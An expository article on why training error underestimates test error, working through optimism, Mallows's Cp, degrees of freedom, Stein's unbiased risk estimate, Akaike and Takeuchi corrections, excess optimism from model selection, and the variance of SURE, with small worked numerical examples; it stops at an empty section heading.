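# Why training error underestimates test error in overparameterised models, and what second-order corrections add

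## Training error, test error and why fitting lowers the first

The training error of a statistical model is its average loss on the data used to fit it. The test error is its expected loss on new observations. Training error is lower on average because fitting adjusts the model to everything in the training data, including random noise that new data will not repeat. Statisticians call the expected difference *optimism*, a term that *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) traces to a 1986 paper by Bradley Efron.

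If we know a model's optimism, we can add it to the training error to estimate the test error without setting any data aside. In the 1970s and early 1980s, Colin Mallows, Hirotugu Akaike and Charles Stein derived such corrections, which are exact or accurate when a model has few parameters for its sample size. Many current models, especially neural networks, have more parameters than training observations and can fit every observation exactly. When they do, their training error is zero regardless of their test error.

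### Regression, leverage and exact fits

Most of the theory concerns regression. There are $n$ observations, each with a vector of inputs $x_i$ and a numerical response

$$y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $f$ is an unknown function and the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ and does not depend on the inputs. The loss is the squared difference between response and prediction.

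A linear model predicts $x^T\beta$, where the vector $\beta$ holds $p$ adjustable numbers, the parameters. Least squares chooses the $\beta$ with the smallest average squared error on the training data. Collect the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$. If its columns are linearly independent, the fitted values are $\hat y = Hy$ with

$$H = X(X^TX)^{-1}X^T.$$

$H$ is called the hat matrix because it maps $y$ to the fitted values $\hat{y}$. Its $i$-th diagonal entry, the leverage of observation $i$, is the amount by which the fitted value at $x_i$ rises when $y_i$ increases by one unit. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and sum to $p$, so the average leverage is $p/n$.

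A model is overparameterised when it has more parameters, $p$, than training observations, $n$. In linear regression with $p > n$, infinitely many coefficient vectors reproduce every training response, unless the inputs are degenerate. A fitted model that reproduces every training response is an interpolating model, and each of its leverages equals 1. The interpolation threshold is the model size at which an exact fit first becomes possible, which is $p = n$ in linear regression.

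Past the threshold, all the candidates have zero training error, so training error cannot rank them. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that good prediction must then come from the algorithm that picks one of them. The standard choice in linear regression is minimum-norm least squares, which takes the coefficient vector of smallest Euclidean length among those that fit the training data best. Below the threshold, if the columns are linearly independent, only one vector fits best and the rule gives ordinary least squares. This rule therefore defines a single family of models that continues through $p = n$.

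### Two kinds of test error

Write $\hat f$ for the fitted model. Its expected training error is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i-\hat f(x_i)\big)^2\Big].$$

There are two common ways to say what "new observations" means. Fixed-X error keeps the training inputs and draws fresh responses $y_i^*$ at each of them:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i^*-\hat f(x_i)\big)^2\,\Big|\,X\Big].$$

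Random-X error draws a fresh pair $(x_0,y_0)$ from the distribution that produced the training data:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_0-\hat f(x_0))^2\big].$$

Optimism is the expected test error minus the expected training error, and it comes in a fixed-X and a random-X version accordingly.

Fixed-X error suits a designed experiment, such as a trial that will repeat the same ten doses. Someone who fits a model to last year's patients and applies it to next year's will have inputs that were not in the training data, and so needs the random-X error. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, consider random-X error the relevant one in nearly all modern machine learning problems. From here on, "test error" without a qualifier means random-X error.

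For smooth functions of a few inputs, the fixed-X and random-X errors are usually close. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, proved that for ordinary least squares the random-X error, averaged over training samples, is at least as large as the fixed-X error. The two can differ greatly for interpolating models. Such a model predicts $y_i$ at $x_i$, so its fixed-X error is the expected squared difference between two independent responses at the same input, which is $2\sigma^2$. Every interpolating model has this same fixed-X error, but their random-X errors vary widely. For some of them, as Patil and colleagues point out, the random-X error approaches $\sigma^2$, the lowest value any predictor can reach.

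### Why an exact minimiser is optimistic

Fitting lowers the training error. A short proof shows that the training error must then be below the test error on average. This proof applies to far more than linear models.

Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of predictors, for instance all linear functions of the inputs. For any predictor $g$ in the class, let $T(g)$ be its average loss on the training sample and $R(g)$ its expected loss on a new observation. If $g$ was fixed before the data arrived, then $\mathbb{E}[T(g)] = R(g)$, because the training observations are then equivalent to new ones for evaluating $g$. Let $\hat f$, which depends on the sample, minimise $T$ over $\mathcal F$, and let $f^*$, which does not, minimise $R$ over $\mathcal F$.

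Start with the training error. On every sample $T(\hat f) \le T(f^*)$, since $f^*$ was one of the candidates that $\hat f$ beat or tied. Taking expectations gives $\mathbb{E}[T(\hat f)] \le R(f^*)$. (This is the general fact that the expected minimum is at most the minimum of the expectations.)

Then the test error. No member of the class predicts new data better than $f^*$, so $R(\hat f) \ge R(f^*)$ on every sample. Putting the two together,

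$$\mathbb{E}[T(\hat f)] \;\le\; R(f^*) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[R(\hat f)].$$

The argument doesn't require squared loss or linearity, and it holds for any ratio of $p$ to $n$. It also holds for fixed-X error if $R$ averages over fresh responses at the training inputs. The least-squares case is Exercise 2.9 in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, which credits it to a homework assignment by Andrew Ng.

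### The smallest example

Suppose we have ten measurements of one unknown quantity $\mu$, each with noise variance 1, and we estimate $\mu$ by their mean $\bar y$. This is least squares with $p = 1$ and a constant input. Every entry of the hat matrix is 1/10, so every leverage is 0.1. Fixed-X and random-X error are equal because there is only one possible input.

The sum of squares around $\mu$ splits into two parts:

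$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}(y_i-\mu)^2=\sum_{i=1}^{10}(y_i-\bar y)^2+10(\bar y-\mu)^2.$$

The left side has expectation 10. The sample mean $\bar y$ has variance 0.1, so the last term has expectation 1. The sum of squares around $\bar y$ therefore has expectation 9, and the expected training error is 9/10 = 0.9. A new measurement differs from $\bar y$ by its own noise, with variance 1, plus the error in $\bar y$, with variance 0.1, so the expected test error is 1.1.

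The best predictor in the class is $\mu$, with error 1. Fitting gives a training error 0.1 lower than this and a test error 0.1 higher, so the optimism is 0.2. This matches the formula $2\sigma^2p/n$, which Rosset and Tibshirani give as the exact fixed-X optimism of least squares with $p$ parameters.

Luo and Zhu (2025), in *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models*, expanded the training and test errors of linear regression for large $n$ and found that the even split holds beyond this example. To order $1/n$, the training error is below the error of the best linear predictor by the same amount as the test error is above it. That amount is $1/n$ times the average squared error of the best linear predictor, weighted by $x^T\Sigma^{-1}x$, where $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[xx^T]$. The weight is large for unusual inputs and has average $p$, so the amount is $\sigma^2p/n$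 when the true function is linear. When the true function isn't linear, the part the linear model cannot represent acts much like additional noise, and the optimism depends on the function being estimated.

These results hold only on average. With normally distributed noise, the training error of a single sample of ten has a standard deviation of about 0.42, twice the average gap between training and test error. In more than a quarter of such samples, the training error exceeds the test error of the fitted mean.

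### Where the premises fail

The proof assumes that new observations follow the same distribution as the training data, that the class of predictors does not depend on the training data, and that the fitted predictor minimises the training error.

Training error can exceed test error when the training data are noisier than the test data. Suppose we fit the mean of ten measurements with noise variance 1, then test it on new measurements from a better instrument with noise variance 0.5. The expected training error is 0.9, while the expected test error is 0.6.

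An analyst who looks at the responses before deciding which inputs to include breaks the second assumption, that the model class is fixed in advance, but this usually widens the gap between training and test error. Choosing the best of many classes by training error amounts to minimising training error over all of them pooled together. The pooled class was fixed in advance, so the proof applies to it, and it can fit more noise than any single class in it.

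The third matters most for neural networks. Luo and Zhu note that a network may settle at a point that does not minimise its training loss, in which case their version of the proof does not apply. This does not necessarily make the gap negative. Before the first training step, the weights do not depend on the data, so expected training and test error are equal. In Luo and Zhu's experiment on a diabetes dataset with 442 samples and ten inputs, the network's gap grew substantially during training, while that of a linear model stayed near zero. Stopping early would have left the network with a smaller but still positive gap.

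The proof above does not cover regularised fits, because they minimise the sum of the training error and a penalty, not the training error alone. In ridge regression, the standard case, the penalty is $\lambda$ times the squared length of the coefficient vector. Luo and Zhu claim that the optimism of regularised fits can be negative.

For any penalty fixed in advance, a variant of the proof shows that expected test error cannot be lower than expected training error. Suppose we fit a second model by the same penalised rule to a second sample of size $n$. On that sample, the first model's loss plus penalty is at least as large as the second model's, because the second model minimises that sum. Both models are fitted the same way to samples from the same distribution, so their expected penalties are equal and cancel when we take expectations. The first model's expected loss on the second sample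 is therefore at least as large as the second model's. The first of these is the first model's expected test error, since the sample is new to it. The second is the second model's expected training error, which equals the first model's. Rosset and Tibshirani use the same cancellation to prove a related result about bias in ridge regression.

Luo and Zhu's optimism for ridge regression can be negative because their derivation replaces the sum of squared residuals with $y^T(I-H_\lambda)y$, where $H_\lambda$ is the ridge version of the hat matrix. The two are equal for ordinary least squares, but for ridge regression the second expression is the sum of squared residuals plus the penalty. The term that can make their optimism negative is this penalty with its sign reversed.

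In the example of the ten measurements, suppose $\mu = 2$ and choose the estimate $m$ that minimises the average squared error plus $m^2$. The solution is $\bar y/2$. Its expected training error is 1.925 and its expected test error is 2.025, so the optimism is 0.1, which is smaller than without the penalty but still positive. The penalty has expectation 1.025, and adding it to the training error changes the gap to −0.925. Logging the penalised objective as training loss can make the gap look negative in the same way.

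Optimism is truly negative only when a rule moves predictions away from the data. Estimating $\mu$ by $-\bar y$ would do this, with an optimism of −0.2, and so would a heavy penalty that pulled the estimate towards $-\bar y$, though nobody would use either. The cancellation fails for this penalty because it depends on the data.

Rosset and Tibshirani showed that heavy ridge penalties can push the random-X error below the fixed-X error, the reverse of the order for least squares. In their simulation of 300 observations of 100 inputs with no signal, the reversal began at a $\lambda$ of about 250. Both quantities are test errors and remain above the training error on average, so the reversal is not negative optimism, though it is easy to mistake for it.

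### A large gap is not the same as a bad model

Overfitting usually means fitting the noise so closely that predictions get worse. Optimism measures only the gap between training and test error, not how high either one is. In the example with $\mu = 2$, the penalty lowers the optimism from 0.2 to 0.1 but raises the test error from 1.1 to 2.025, so choosing the estimate with the smaller optimism would give worse predictions.

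An interpolating model has zero training error, so its optimism, the gap between test and training error, equals its entire test error. Even for the best possible predictor, that gap can't fall below the noise variance. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that no bound on the optimism of such a model can be tighter than the noise level, however much training data there is. It also remarks that "benign overfitting", the current name for exact fits that predict well, sounds like a contradiction because "overfitting" already implies poor prediction.

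*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a network with more than 1.5 million parameters, trained on 50,000 examples in ten classes. Measured as the share of wrong answers, its training error was zero and its test error was roughly 10%, so all of its test error is optimism, the gap between test and training error. Random guessing among ten equally common classes has no optimism but would be wrong 90% of the time.

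## The classical corrections of Mallows, Stein and Akaike

In the example of the ten measurements, raising one measurement by a unit raised the fitted mean by a tenth of a unit, and the optimism was 0.2. For squared error, fixed-X optimism is exactly twice the average covariance between a response and its fitted value. That covariance depends on the distribution of the data, which we don't know, so a usable correction requires deriving it from the fitting rule or estimating it from the sample. Mallows did this for linear rules and Stein for smooth nonlinear ones. Akaike started from likelihoods, but his correction agrees with Mallows's for least squares when the noise is normal with known variance.

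### The covariance identity

Keep the training inputs fixed and write $\mu_i=f(x_i)$ for the mean response at $x_i$. Let $\hat y_i$ be the fitted value there, from any fitting rule at all, and let $y_i^*$ be a fresh response at the same input. Multiplying out the squares gives

$$(y_i^*-\hat y_i)^2-(y_i-\hat y_i)^2=\big(y_i^{*2}-y_i^2\big)-2\hat y_i\,y_i^*+2\hat y_i\,y_i .$$

Now take expectations. The bracket has mean zero because $y_i^*$ and $y_i$ have the same distribution. The fresh response is independent of the training data, and therefore of $\hat y_i$, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat y_i y_i^*]=\mu_i\,\mathbb{E}[\hat y_i]$. This leaves

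$$2\,\mathbb{E}[\hat y_i y_i]-2\mu_i\,\mathbb{E}[\hat y_i]=2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i,y_i),$$

since $\mu_i$ is also the mean of $y_i$. Averaging over the observations,

$$\text{fixed-X optimism}=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i,y_i).$$

The identity doesn't assume normal noise, a linear rule or a model class that contains $f$. If we fit a straight line to a curve by least squares, the misfit adds the same amount to the training error and the fixed-X error, so it cancels from their difference. The identity also holds past the interpolation threshold. An interpolating model has $\hat y_i=y_i$, so each covariance is $\sigma^2$ and the optimism is $2\sigma^2$, which is the fixed-X error we found earlier for such models.

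The fitted values in the identity are those of the whole procedure. If an analyst tries five models and reports one, $\hat y_i$ is the fitted value from whichever model was chosen, and the covariance includes the effect of that choice.

Efron (1986) proved the general statement in *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* for a family of losses that includes squared error, the share of wrong answers and the deviance (minus twice the log-likelihood). For the share of wrong answers, the optimism is $2/n$ times the sum of the covariances between the true labels, coded 0 and 1, and the predicted labels. For the deviance, the predicted log-odds replace the predicted labels. His proof for binary data uses only the mean of the new labels, so the training labels may be correlated.

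Efron's example was a professional football player's record of 100 field-goal attempts. A logistic regression with two parameters predicted success from distance and got 31 of the 100 kicks wrong, a training error of 0.310. The estimated optimism was only 0.012. On a random subset of 20 kicks, the same model got 8 wrong, and the estimated optimism rose to 0.066.

### Mallows's Cp and degrees of freedom

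For least squares the fitted values are $\hat y=Hy$, so $\hat y_i=\sum_j H_{ij}y_j$. If the noise terms are uncorrelated and have equal variance, only the term with $j=i$ contributes to the covariance with $y_i$, and

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i,y_i)=\sigma^2H_{ii}.$$

This is the noise variance times the leverage. The leverages sum to $p$, so the optimism is $2\sigma^2p/n$, and

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\hat y_i)^2+\frac{2\sigma^2p}{n}$$

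is an unbiased estimate of the fixed-X error at any sample size.

Mallows (1973), in *Some Comments on C P*, used a rescaled version. His statistic is

$$C_p=\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{\hat\sigma^2}-n+2p,$$

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals and $\hat\sigma^2$ an estimate of the noise variance. Multiplying by $\sigma^2/n$ and adding $\sigma^2$ turns it into the estimate above. On this scale, a model that leaves out nothing important has a $C_p$ near $p$, because its RSS is about $(n-p)\sigma^2$. Mallows plotted $C_p$ against $p$ for many subsets of the inputs and looked for points near that line.

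Mallows computed $\hat\sigma^2$ from the residuals of the largest model under consideration. Using a smaller model's own residuals would count any structure it omits as noise, and Efron showed that the correction is then too large on average unless the smaller model contains the true mean. But the largest model provides no estimate when it has as many parameters as observations, because its residual sum of squares and the divisor $n-p$ are then both zero.

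The same calculation works for any rule of the form $\hat y=Hy$, provided that $H$ depends on the inputs and not on the responses. The sum of covariances is then $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. This suggests a general measure of how closely a rule follows its data, the degrees of freedom:

$$\mathrm{df}=\frac1{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i,y_i),\qquad \text{fixed-X optimism}=\frac{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{df}}{n}.$$

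Least squares has $p$ degrees of freedom. A moving average over five neighbouring points has about $n/5$, because each response has a weight of one fifth in its own fitted value.

Ridge regression shows how degrees of freedom can differ from the parameter count. Let $\lambda$ times the squared length of the coefficients be added to the *sum* of squared errors, so that $H_\lambda=X(X^TX+\lambda I)^{-1}X^T$. Write $X=UDV^T$, the singular value decomposition, in which $U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns and $D$ is diagonal with entries $d_1,d_2,\dots$. Substituting gives $H_\lambda=UD(D^2+\lambda I)^{-1}DU^T$, and therefore

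$$\mathrm{df}(\lambda)=\mathrm{tr}(H_\lambda)=\sum_i\frac{d_i^2}{d_i^2+\lambda}.$$

Each term is the fraction of the data's variation that the fit retains along one direction. Suppose there are 20 observations of three inputs, with $\sigma^2=1$ and squared singular values of 100, 10 and 1. Least squares has three degrees of freedom and an optimism of 0.30. With $\lambda=10$, the three fractions are 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09, which sum to 1.5, so the optimism halves to 0.15. The penalty barely changes the fit along the direction in which the inputs vary most and nearly removes it along the direction in which they vary least.

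The formula also gives the same optimism as before for the penalised mean of the ten measurements. Adding a penalty of $m^2$ to the average squared error is equivalent to adding $10m^2$ to the sum, so $\lambda=10$. The input is a column of ten ones, so $d^2=10$. The fit therefore has half a degree of freedom, and its optimism is $2\times0.5/10=0.1$.

When $p>n$, at most $n$ singular values of the input matrix are nonzero, so a ridge fit has fewer than $n$ degrees of freedom even with a million parameters. As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the degrees of freedom rise to $n$ if the inputs allow an exact fit.

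Mallows extended his criterion to ridge regression in the same paper and tried it on a dataset with ten inputs. Hoerl and Kennard, who had proposed ridge regression, recommended a penalty between 0.2 and 0.3 for these data. The extended criterion pointed to a value nearer 0.02.

### Stein's lemma and the correction for nonlinear rules

A nonlinear rule has no fixed matrix $H$ from which to read off the covariances. Stein (1981), in *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*, found an unbiased estimate of risk for nearly arbitrary rules when the noise is normal. It rests on one fact about the normal distribution. If $Z$ is standard normal, and $g$ is a function that we can recover by integrating its derivative, with $\mathbb{E}|g'(Z)|$ finite, then

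$$\mathbb{E}[Z\,g(Z)]=\mathbb{E}[g'(Z)].$$

To prove it, let $\varphi$ be the standard normal density, whose derivative is $\varphi'(t)=-t\varphi(t)$. Hence $\varphi(w)=\int_w^\infty t\varphi(t)\,dt$. Insert this into the positive half of $\mathbb{E}[g'(Z)]$ and change the order of integration:

$$\int_0^\infty g'(w)\varphi(w)\,dw=\int_0^\infty t\varphi(t)\int_0^t g'(w)\,dw\,dt=\int_0^\infty t\varphi(t)\,[g(t)-g(0)]\,dt.$$

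The exchange is valid because $\mathbb{E}|g'(Z)|$ is finite. On the negative half, $\varphi(w)=-\int_{-\infty}^w t\varphi(t)\,dt$, and the same steps give the same integrand over the negative numbers. Adding the halves gives $\mathbb{E}[g'(Z)]=\mathbb{E}[Z(g(Z)-g(0))]$. Since $Z$ has mean zero, the $g(0)$ term vanishes, which proves the lemma.

The lemma can fail without the condition on $g$, as it does for the step function that is 0 for negative $z$ and 1 for positive $z$. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the right side of the lemma would be 0, but the left side is $\int_0^\infty t\varphi(t)\,dt=\varphi(0)$, about 0.40.

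Now return to regression and hold every response except $y_i$ fixed. Write $y_i=\mu_i+\sigma Z$ and apply the lemma to $\hat y_i$ as a function of $Z$, whose derivative is $\sigma\,\partial\hat y_i/\partial y_i$. Since $\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i,y_i)=\mathbb{E}[\sigma Z\,\hat y_i]$, averaging over the other responses gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i,y_i)=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial\hat y_i}{\partial y_i}\Big].$$

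We can compute the derivative from the sample, whereas the covariance was unknown. Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE, is therefore

$$\mathrm{SURE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\hat y_i)^2+\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\partial\hat y_i}{\partial y_i}.$$

For a linear rule, the derivative is the leverage $H_{ii}$, and SURE equals Mallows's estimate. For a nonlinear rule, the derivative is a leverage that varies from sample to sample.

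SURE needs more assumptions than the covariance identity. The noise must be normal with known variance, and the fitted values must be weakly differentiable in the responses, with derivatives of finite expectation. Weak differentiability allows kinks but not jumps. SURE therefore applies to the lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, because its fitted values have kinks where a coefficient reaches zero but no jumps. When the inputs are in general position, the lasso's sum of derivatives is the number of inputs with nonzero coefficients. SURE doesn't apply to picking the subset of inputs with the lowest $C_p$, because a tiny change in one response can change which subset is chosen and make the fitted values jump.

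Simulation can replace the derivative when these conditions fail. In *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021), Efron describes how to draw new responses from a fitted probability model, apply the whole procedure to each simulated dataset, and compute the sample covariance between responses and fitted values. This works for rules with jumps and for binary data, but if the fitted probability model is wrong, the estimated test error tends to be too low.

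### Akaike, Takeuchi and general likelihoods

Akaike's criterion measures loss by the negative log-likelihood $\ell(z,\theta)$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that a model with $p$ parameters $\theta$ assigns to an observation $z$. In regression, $z$ is a pair $(x,y)$ and the density is that of $y$ given $x$. As before, $T(\theta)$ is the average loss on the training data and $R(\theta)$ is the expected loss on a new observation. The fitted parameters $\hat\theta$ minimise $T$, and $\theta^*$ minimises $R$.

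Two matrices determine the leading term of the gap. The curvature $J=\nabla^2R(\theta^*)$ measures how fast the expected loss rises as we move away from $\theta^*$. The gradient variance $K$ is the covariance matrix of $\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$ over observations, and measures how much the gradient varies from one observation to another. This gradient has mean zero because $\theta^*$ minimises $R$.

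The training gradient vanishes at $\hat\theta$. Expanding it around $\theta^*$, and replacing the curvature of $T$ with that of $R$, which it approaches as $n$ grows, we get

$$0=\nabla T(\hat\theta)\approx\nabla T(\theta^*)+J(\hat\theta-\theta^*),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\theta-\theta^*\approx-J^{-1}\nabla T(\theta^*).$$

The vector $\nabla T(\theta^*)$ is an average of $n$ independent gradients, so its covariance matrix is $K/n$. It follows that

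$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^TJ(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\big]\approx\frac{\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}K)}{n}.$$

Near its minimum at $\theta^*$, $R$ is approximately quadratic, so the expected test error exceeds $R(\theta^*)$ by half this amount. Near its minimum at $\hat\theta$, $T$ is approximately quadratic with the same curvature, so the expected training error lies below $\mathbb{E}[T(\theta^*)]=R(\theta^*)$ by the other half. Together,

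$$\mathbb{E}[R(\hat\theta)]-\mathbb{E}[T(\hat\theta)]\approx\frac{\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}K)}{n}.$$

Kei Takeuchi published this correction in 1976. It is first-order in $1/n$, and its derivation assumes a smooth loss, a single best $\theta^*$ with invertible curvature, and a $p$ that stays fixed as $n$ grows.

If the model is correct, $K$ equals $J$. For every $\theta$ the density $e^{-\ell(z,\theta)}$ integrates to 1, so the derivatives of that integral are zero. Differentiating twice with respect to $\theta$ gives

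$$\int\big(\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^T-\nabla^2\ell\big)\,e^{-\ell(z,\theta)}\,dz=0.$$

When the data come from the model with $\theta=\theta^*$, this integral is an expectation over the data, and the equation becomes $K=J$. Then $J^{-1}K$ is the $p\times p$ identity matrix, and its trace is $p$. In regression, the same argument applies to the density of $y$ at each $x$. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) uses $p$ as the value of the trace. It is usually written as minus twice the total log-likelihood plus $2p$, which is $2n$ times the sum of the training error and $p/n$.

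For linear regression with normal noise of known variance, the loss is the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. Adding $p/n$ to that loss is therefore the same as adding $2\sigma^2p/n$ to the squared error, which is Mallows's penalty.

Takeuchi's trace can be far from $p$ when the model is wrong. Suppose we fit the mean of ten measurements with a model that fixes the noise variance at 1, but the true variance is 4. The loss is $(y-m)^2/2$ plus a constant, so $J=1$ and $K=4$, and Takeuchi's correction is 4/10. This equals the true gap, since the expected training error is 1.8 and the expected test error is 2.2, leaving out the constant. Akaike's correction is 1/10, a quarter of the true gap. Heavy tails can also make the trace larger than $p$. If we fit the mean and variance of a normal distribution to data from a double-exponential distribution, the trace is 3.5, although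 the model has two parameters.

Only the step that sets $K=J$ in the derivation uses the fact that the loss is a log-likelihood. With squared error as the loss, Takeuchi's correction $\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}K)/n$ is the optimism that Luo and Zhu obtained for linear regression with random inputs.

Takeuchi's correction requires estimates of $J$ and $K$, usually obtained by averaging the second derivatives and the products of gradients over the training data at $\hat\theta$. This method fails for interpolating models. Under squared error, an interpolating model has zero residuals, so the gradient is zero at every training point and the estimate of $K$ is zero. The estimated correction is then also zero, or undefined if the estimate of $J$ has no inverse, as in linear regression with $p>n$.

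Akaike's parameter count can be inaccurate at moderate sample sizes even when the model is correct. Efron fitted a logistic regression with 17 parameters to data on 200 transplant recipients, 138 of whom developed anaemia. Treating the fitted probabilities as the truth, he simulated 100 new sets of outcomes, refitted the regression to each and estimated the sum of covariances. For a correct model this sum should be close to $p=17$, but the estimates averaged 23.08, with a standard error of 0.40, even though $p/n$ was only 0.085.

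Sakata (2022), in *Prediction Errors for Penalized Regressions based on Generalized Approximate Message Passing*, analysed penalised models theoretically and found the same split. The $C_p$ criterion, the information criteria and leave-one-out error agree when there are few parameters but differ when parameters outnumber observations. Dropping one approximation from the derivation of Takeuchi's criterion brings it close to leave-one-out error.

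### Choosing the minimum brings the optimism back

People mostly use these criteria to choose among models, and the chosen model's score is then biased for the same reason that training error is optimistic. Each model's SURE is unbiased when we fix the model in advance, but the lowest SURE in a collection is usually low partly by luck. *Excess Optimism*, by Tibshirani and Rosset, defines the bias named in its title as the expected test error of the selected model minus the expected value of the minimum SURE. Test error here means fixed-X error throughout.

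Suppose there are 100 observations, 20 orthogonal inputs that have no effect on the response, and a known noise variance of 1. Let $t$ be an input's estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. Dropping the input raises the residual sum of squares by $t^2$ and lowers the penalty by 2, so minimising $C_p$ keeps exactly those inputs with $t^2>2$. Each $t$ is standard normal here, so each input is kept with probability 0.157, and on average about three of the twenty are kept.

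$C_p$ counts one degree of freedom for each selected input, or 0.157 per input on average. The true value, given by the covariance, is $\mathbb{E}[t^2]$ restricted to $t^2>2$, or 0.572. Stein's formula misses the difference of 0.415 because the selection rule jumps at $t=\pm\sqrt2$. The selected model has an expected fixed-X error of 1.114, but its $C_p$ estimate averages 0.948. That is below the noise variance of 1, the lowest expected error any predictor can achieve. The excess optimism per input is $2\times0.415=0.83$ in units of $\sigma^2$, before dividing by $n$. Tibshirani and Rosset report that Leo Breiman obtained roughly 0.84 in 1992.

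The bias is much smaller when the candidates are few or closely related. Consider $n$ normal observations, each with its own unknown mean, and the rule that multiplies all of them by a common factor $c$ between 0 and 1. For fixed $c$ this rule has $nc$ degrees of freedom. Minimising SURE over $c$ gives

$$\hat c=1-\frac{n\sigma^2}{\|y\|^2},$$

or zero if this is negative. Since $\hat c$ depends on $y$, the derivatives of the fitted values $\hat c\,y_i$ have an extra part, and they sum to $n\hat c+2(1-\hat c)$. Tuning therefore costs at most two degrees of freedom, however large $n$ is. We can also remove the bias by adding $2(1-\hat c)$ to the count. The tuned rule is almost identical to the James–Stein estimator, a famous shrinkage rule that has $n-2$ in place of $n$.

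For nested models, in which each candidate adds inputs to the previous one, Tibshirani and Rosset proved that the excess optimism is between 0 and 10 degrees of freedom when there is no signal, however many candidates there are. They also showed that the selected model's expected test error exceeds that of the best candidate by no more than this excess, so a small excess guarantees that selection did little harm. They could not prove that the excess is never negative in general, though they found no counterexample. Ridge regression tuned by SURE remains difficult even with normal noise, because SURE can have several local minima in $\lambda$ and the chosen $\lambda$ can jump between them.

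Mallows warned in 1973 against simply choosing the model with the lowest $C_p$. For orthogonal inputs and a large sample, he calculated that this model estimates the mean responses better than least squares fitted to all inputs when most true coefficients are within 0.78 standard errors of zero. In the worst case, with every coefficient 1.88 standard errors from zero, its squared error is 65% higher than that of least squares. In the dataset with ten inputs, he could not rule out 39 of the 58 subsets whose $C_p$ was available.

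### An unbiased estimate still varies

SURE is correct on average over samples but can be far off on any one sample. Efron's 2021 article gives an example with 20 points, noise of variance 2 and a fourth-degree polynomial, which has five parameters. The training error was 1.99, which is 0.41 below the fitted curve's fixed-X error of 2.40. Adding $2\sigma^2p/n=1.00$ to the training error gives 2.99, which is 0.59 above the fixed-X error.

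The estimated correction may even tend to be smaller for samples where the actual gap is larger. Efron (1986) fitted logistic regressions to 100 simulated samples of 20 observations each. The training error averaged 0.254 and the test error 0.342, and his estimate of the optimism was nearly unbiased for the average gap of 0.088. But across samples, the estimate's correlation with the actual gap was −0.84. A likely reason is that when a sample's classes are unusually well separated, the training error is low, which makes the gap large, while the fitted probabilities are close to 0 or 1, which makes the estimated optimism small.

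Bellec and Zhang (2021), in *Second-Order Stein*, derived a formula for the size of such errors. In one dimension, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Zg(Z)-g'(Z))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[g(Z)^2+g'(Z)^2\big].$$

By Stein's lemma, $Zg-g'$ has mean zero, and this formula gives its variance. To prove the formula, we first apply the lemma to a product $gh$, which gives $\mathbb{E}[(Zg-g')h]=\mathbb{E}[gh']$. If $h=Zg-g'$, then $h'=g+Zg'-g''$, and the right side becomes $\mathbb{E}[g^2+Zgg'-gg'']$. Applying the lemma again turns $\mathbb{E}[Zgg']$ into $\mathbb{E}[g'^2+gg'']$, so the terms with second derivatives cancel, leaving $\mathbb{E}[g^2+g'^2]$. Because of this cancellation, the result extends to functions with only one derivative, such as the lasso's fitted values, whereas Stein's 1981 estimate of SURE's accuracy needed two derivatives.

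"Second-order" here refers to the variance. SURE is already exact for the average gap between training and test error in the fixed-X setting, so the formula adds no further term to that gap.

From the version of this formula for $n$ dimensions, Bellec and Zhang built an unbiased estimate of SURE's own mean squared error, which they call "SURE for SURE". With SURE and the fixed-X error both measured per observation, it is

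$$\frac1{n^2}\Big[4\sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\hat y_i)^2+4\sigma^4\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial\hat y_i}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial\hat y_j}{\partial y_i}-2n\sigma^4\Big].$$

For least squares with a correct model, the sum of squared residuals has expectation $(n-p)\sigma^2$ and the double sum equals $\mathrm{tr}(H^2)=p$. The whole expression then has expectation $2\sigma^4/n$, so SURE typically differs from the fixed-X error of the fitted model by about $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/n}$, regardless of $p$. In the polynomial example this is 0.63, and the actual difference was 0.59. For 100 observations with unit noise variance it is 0.14, which is larger than the correction $2\sigma^2p/n$ for any model with seven parameters or fewer.

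SURE compares two models more precisely than it estimates the error of either one, because much of its estimation error comes from the noise in the training responses and is the same for both. For the difference between two models' SURE values, Bellec and Zhang's estimate of the mean squared error depends only on how far the two sets of fitted values differ and on the derivatives of that difference. Suppose one least-squares model adds a single useless input to another, with 100 observations and unit noise variance. The error in the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 0.028, a fifth of the standard deviation for one model alone. But the useless input raises the fixed-X error by only 0.01 on average, and SURE is lower for the larger model in about 16% of samples.

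## Second-order terms when the parameter count approaches the sample size

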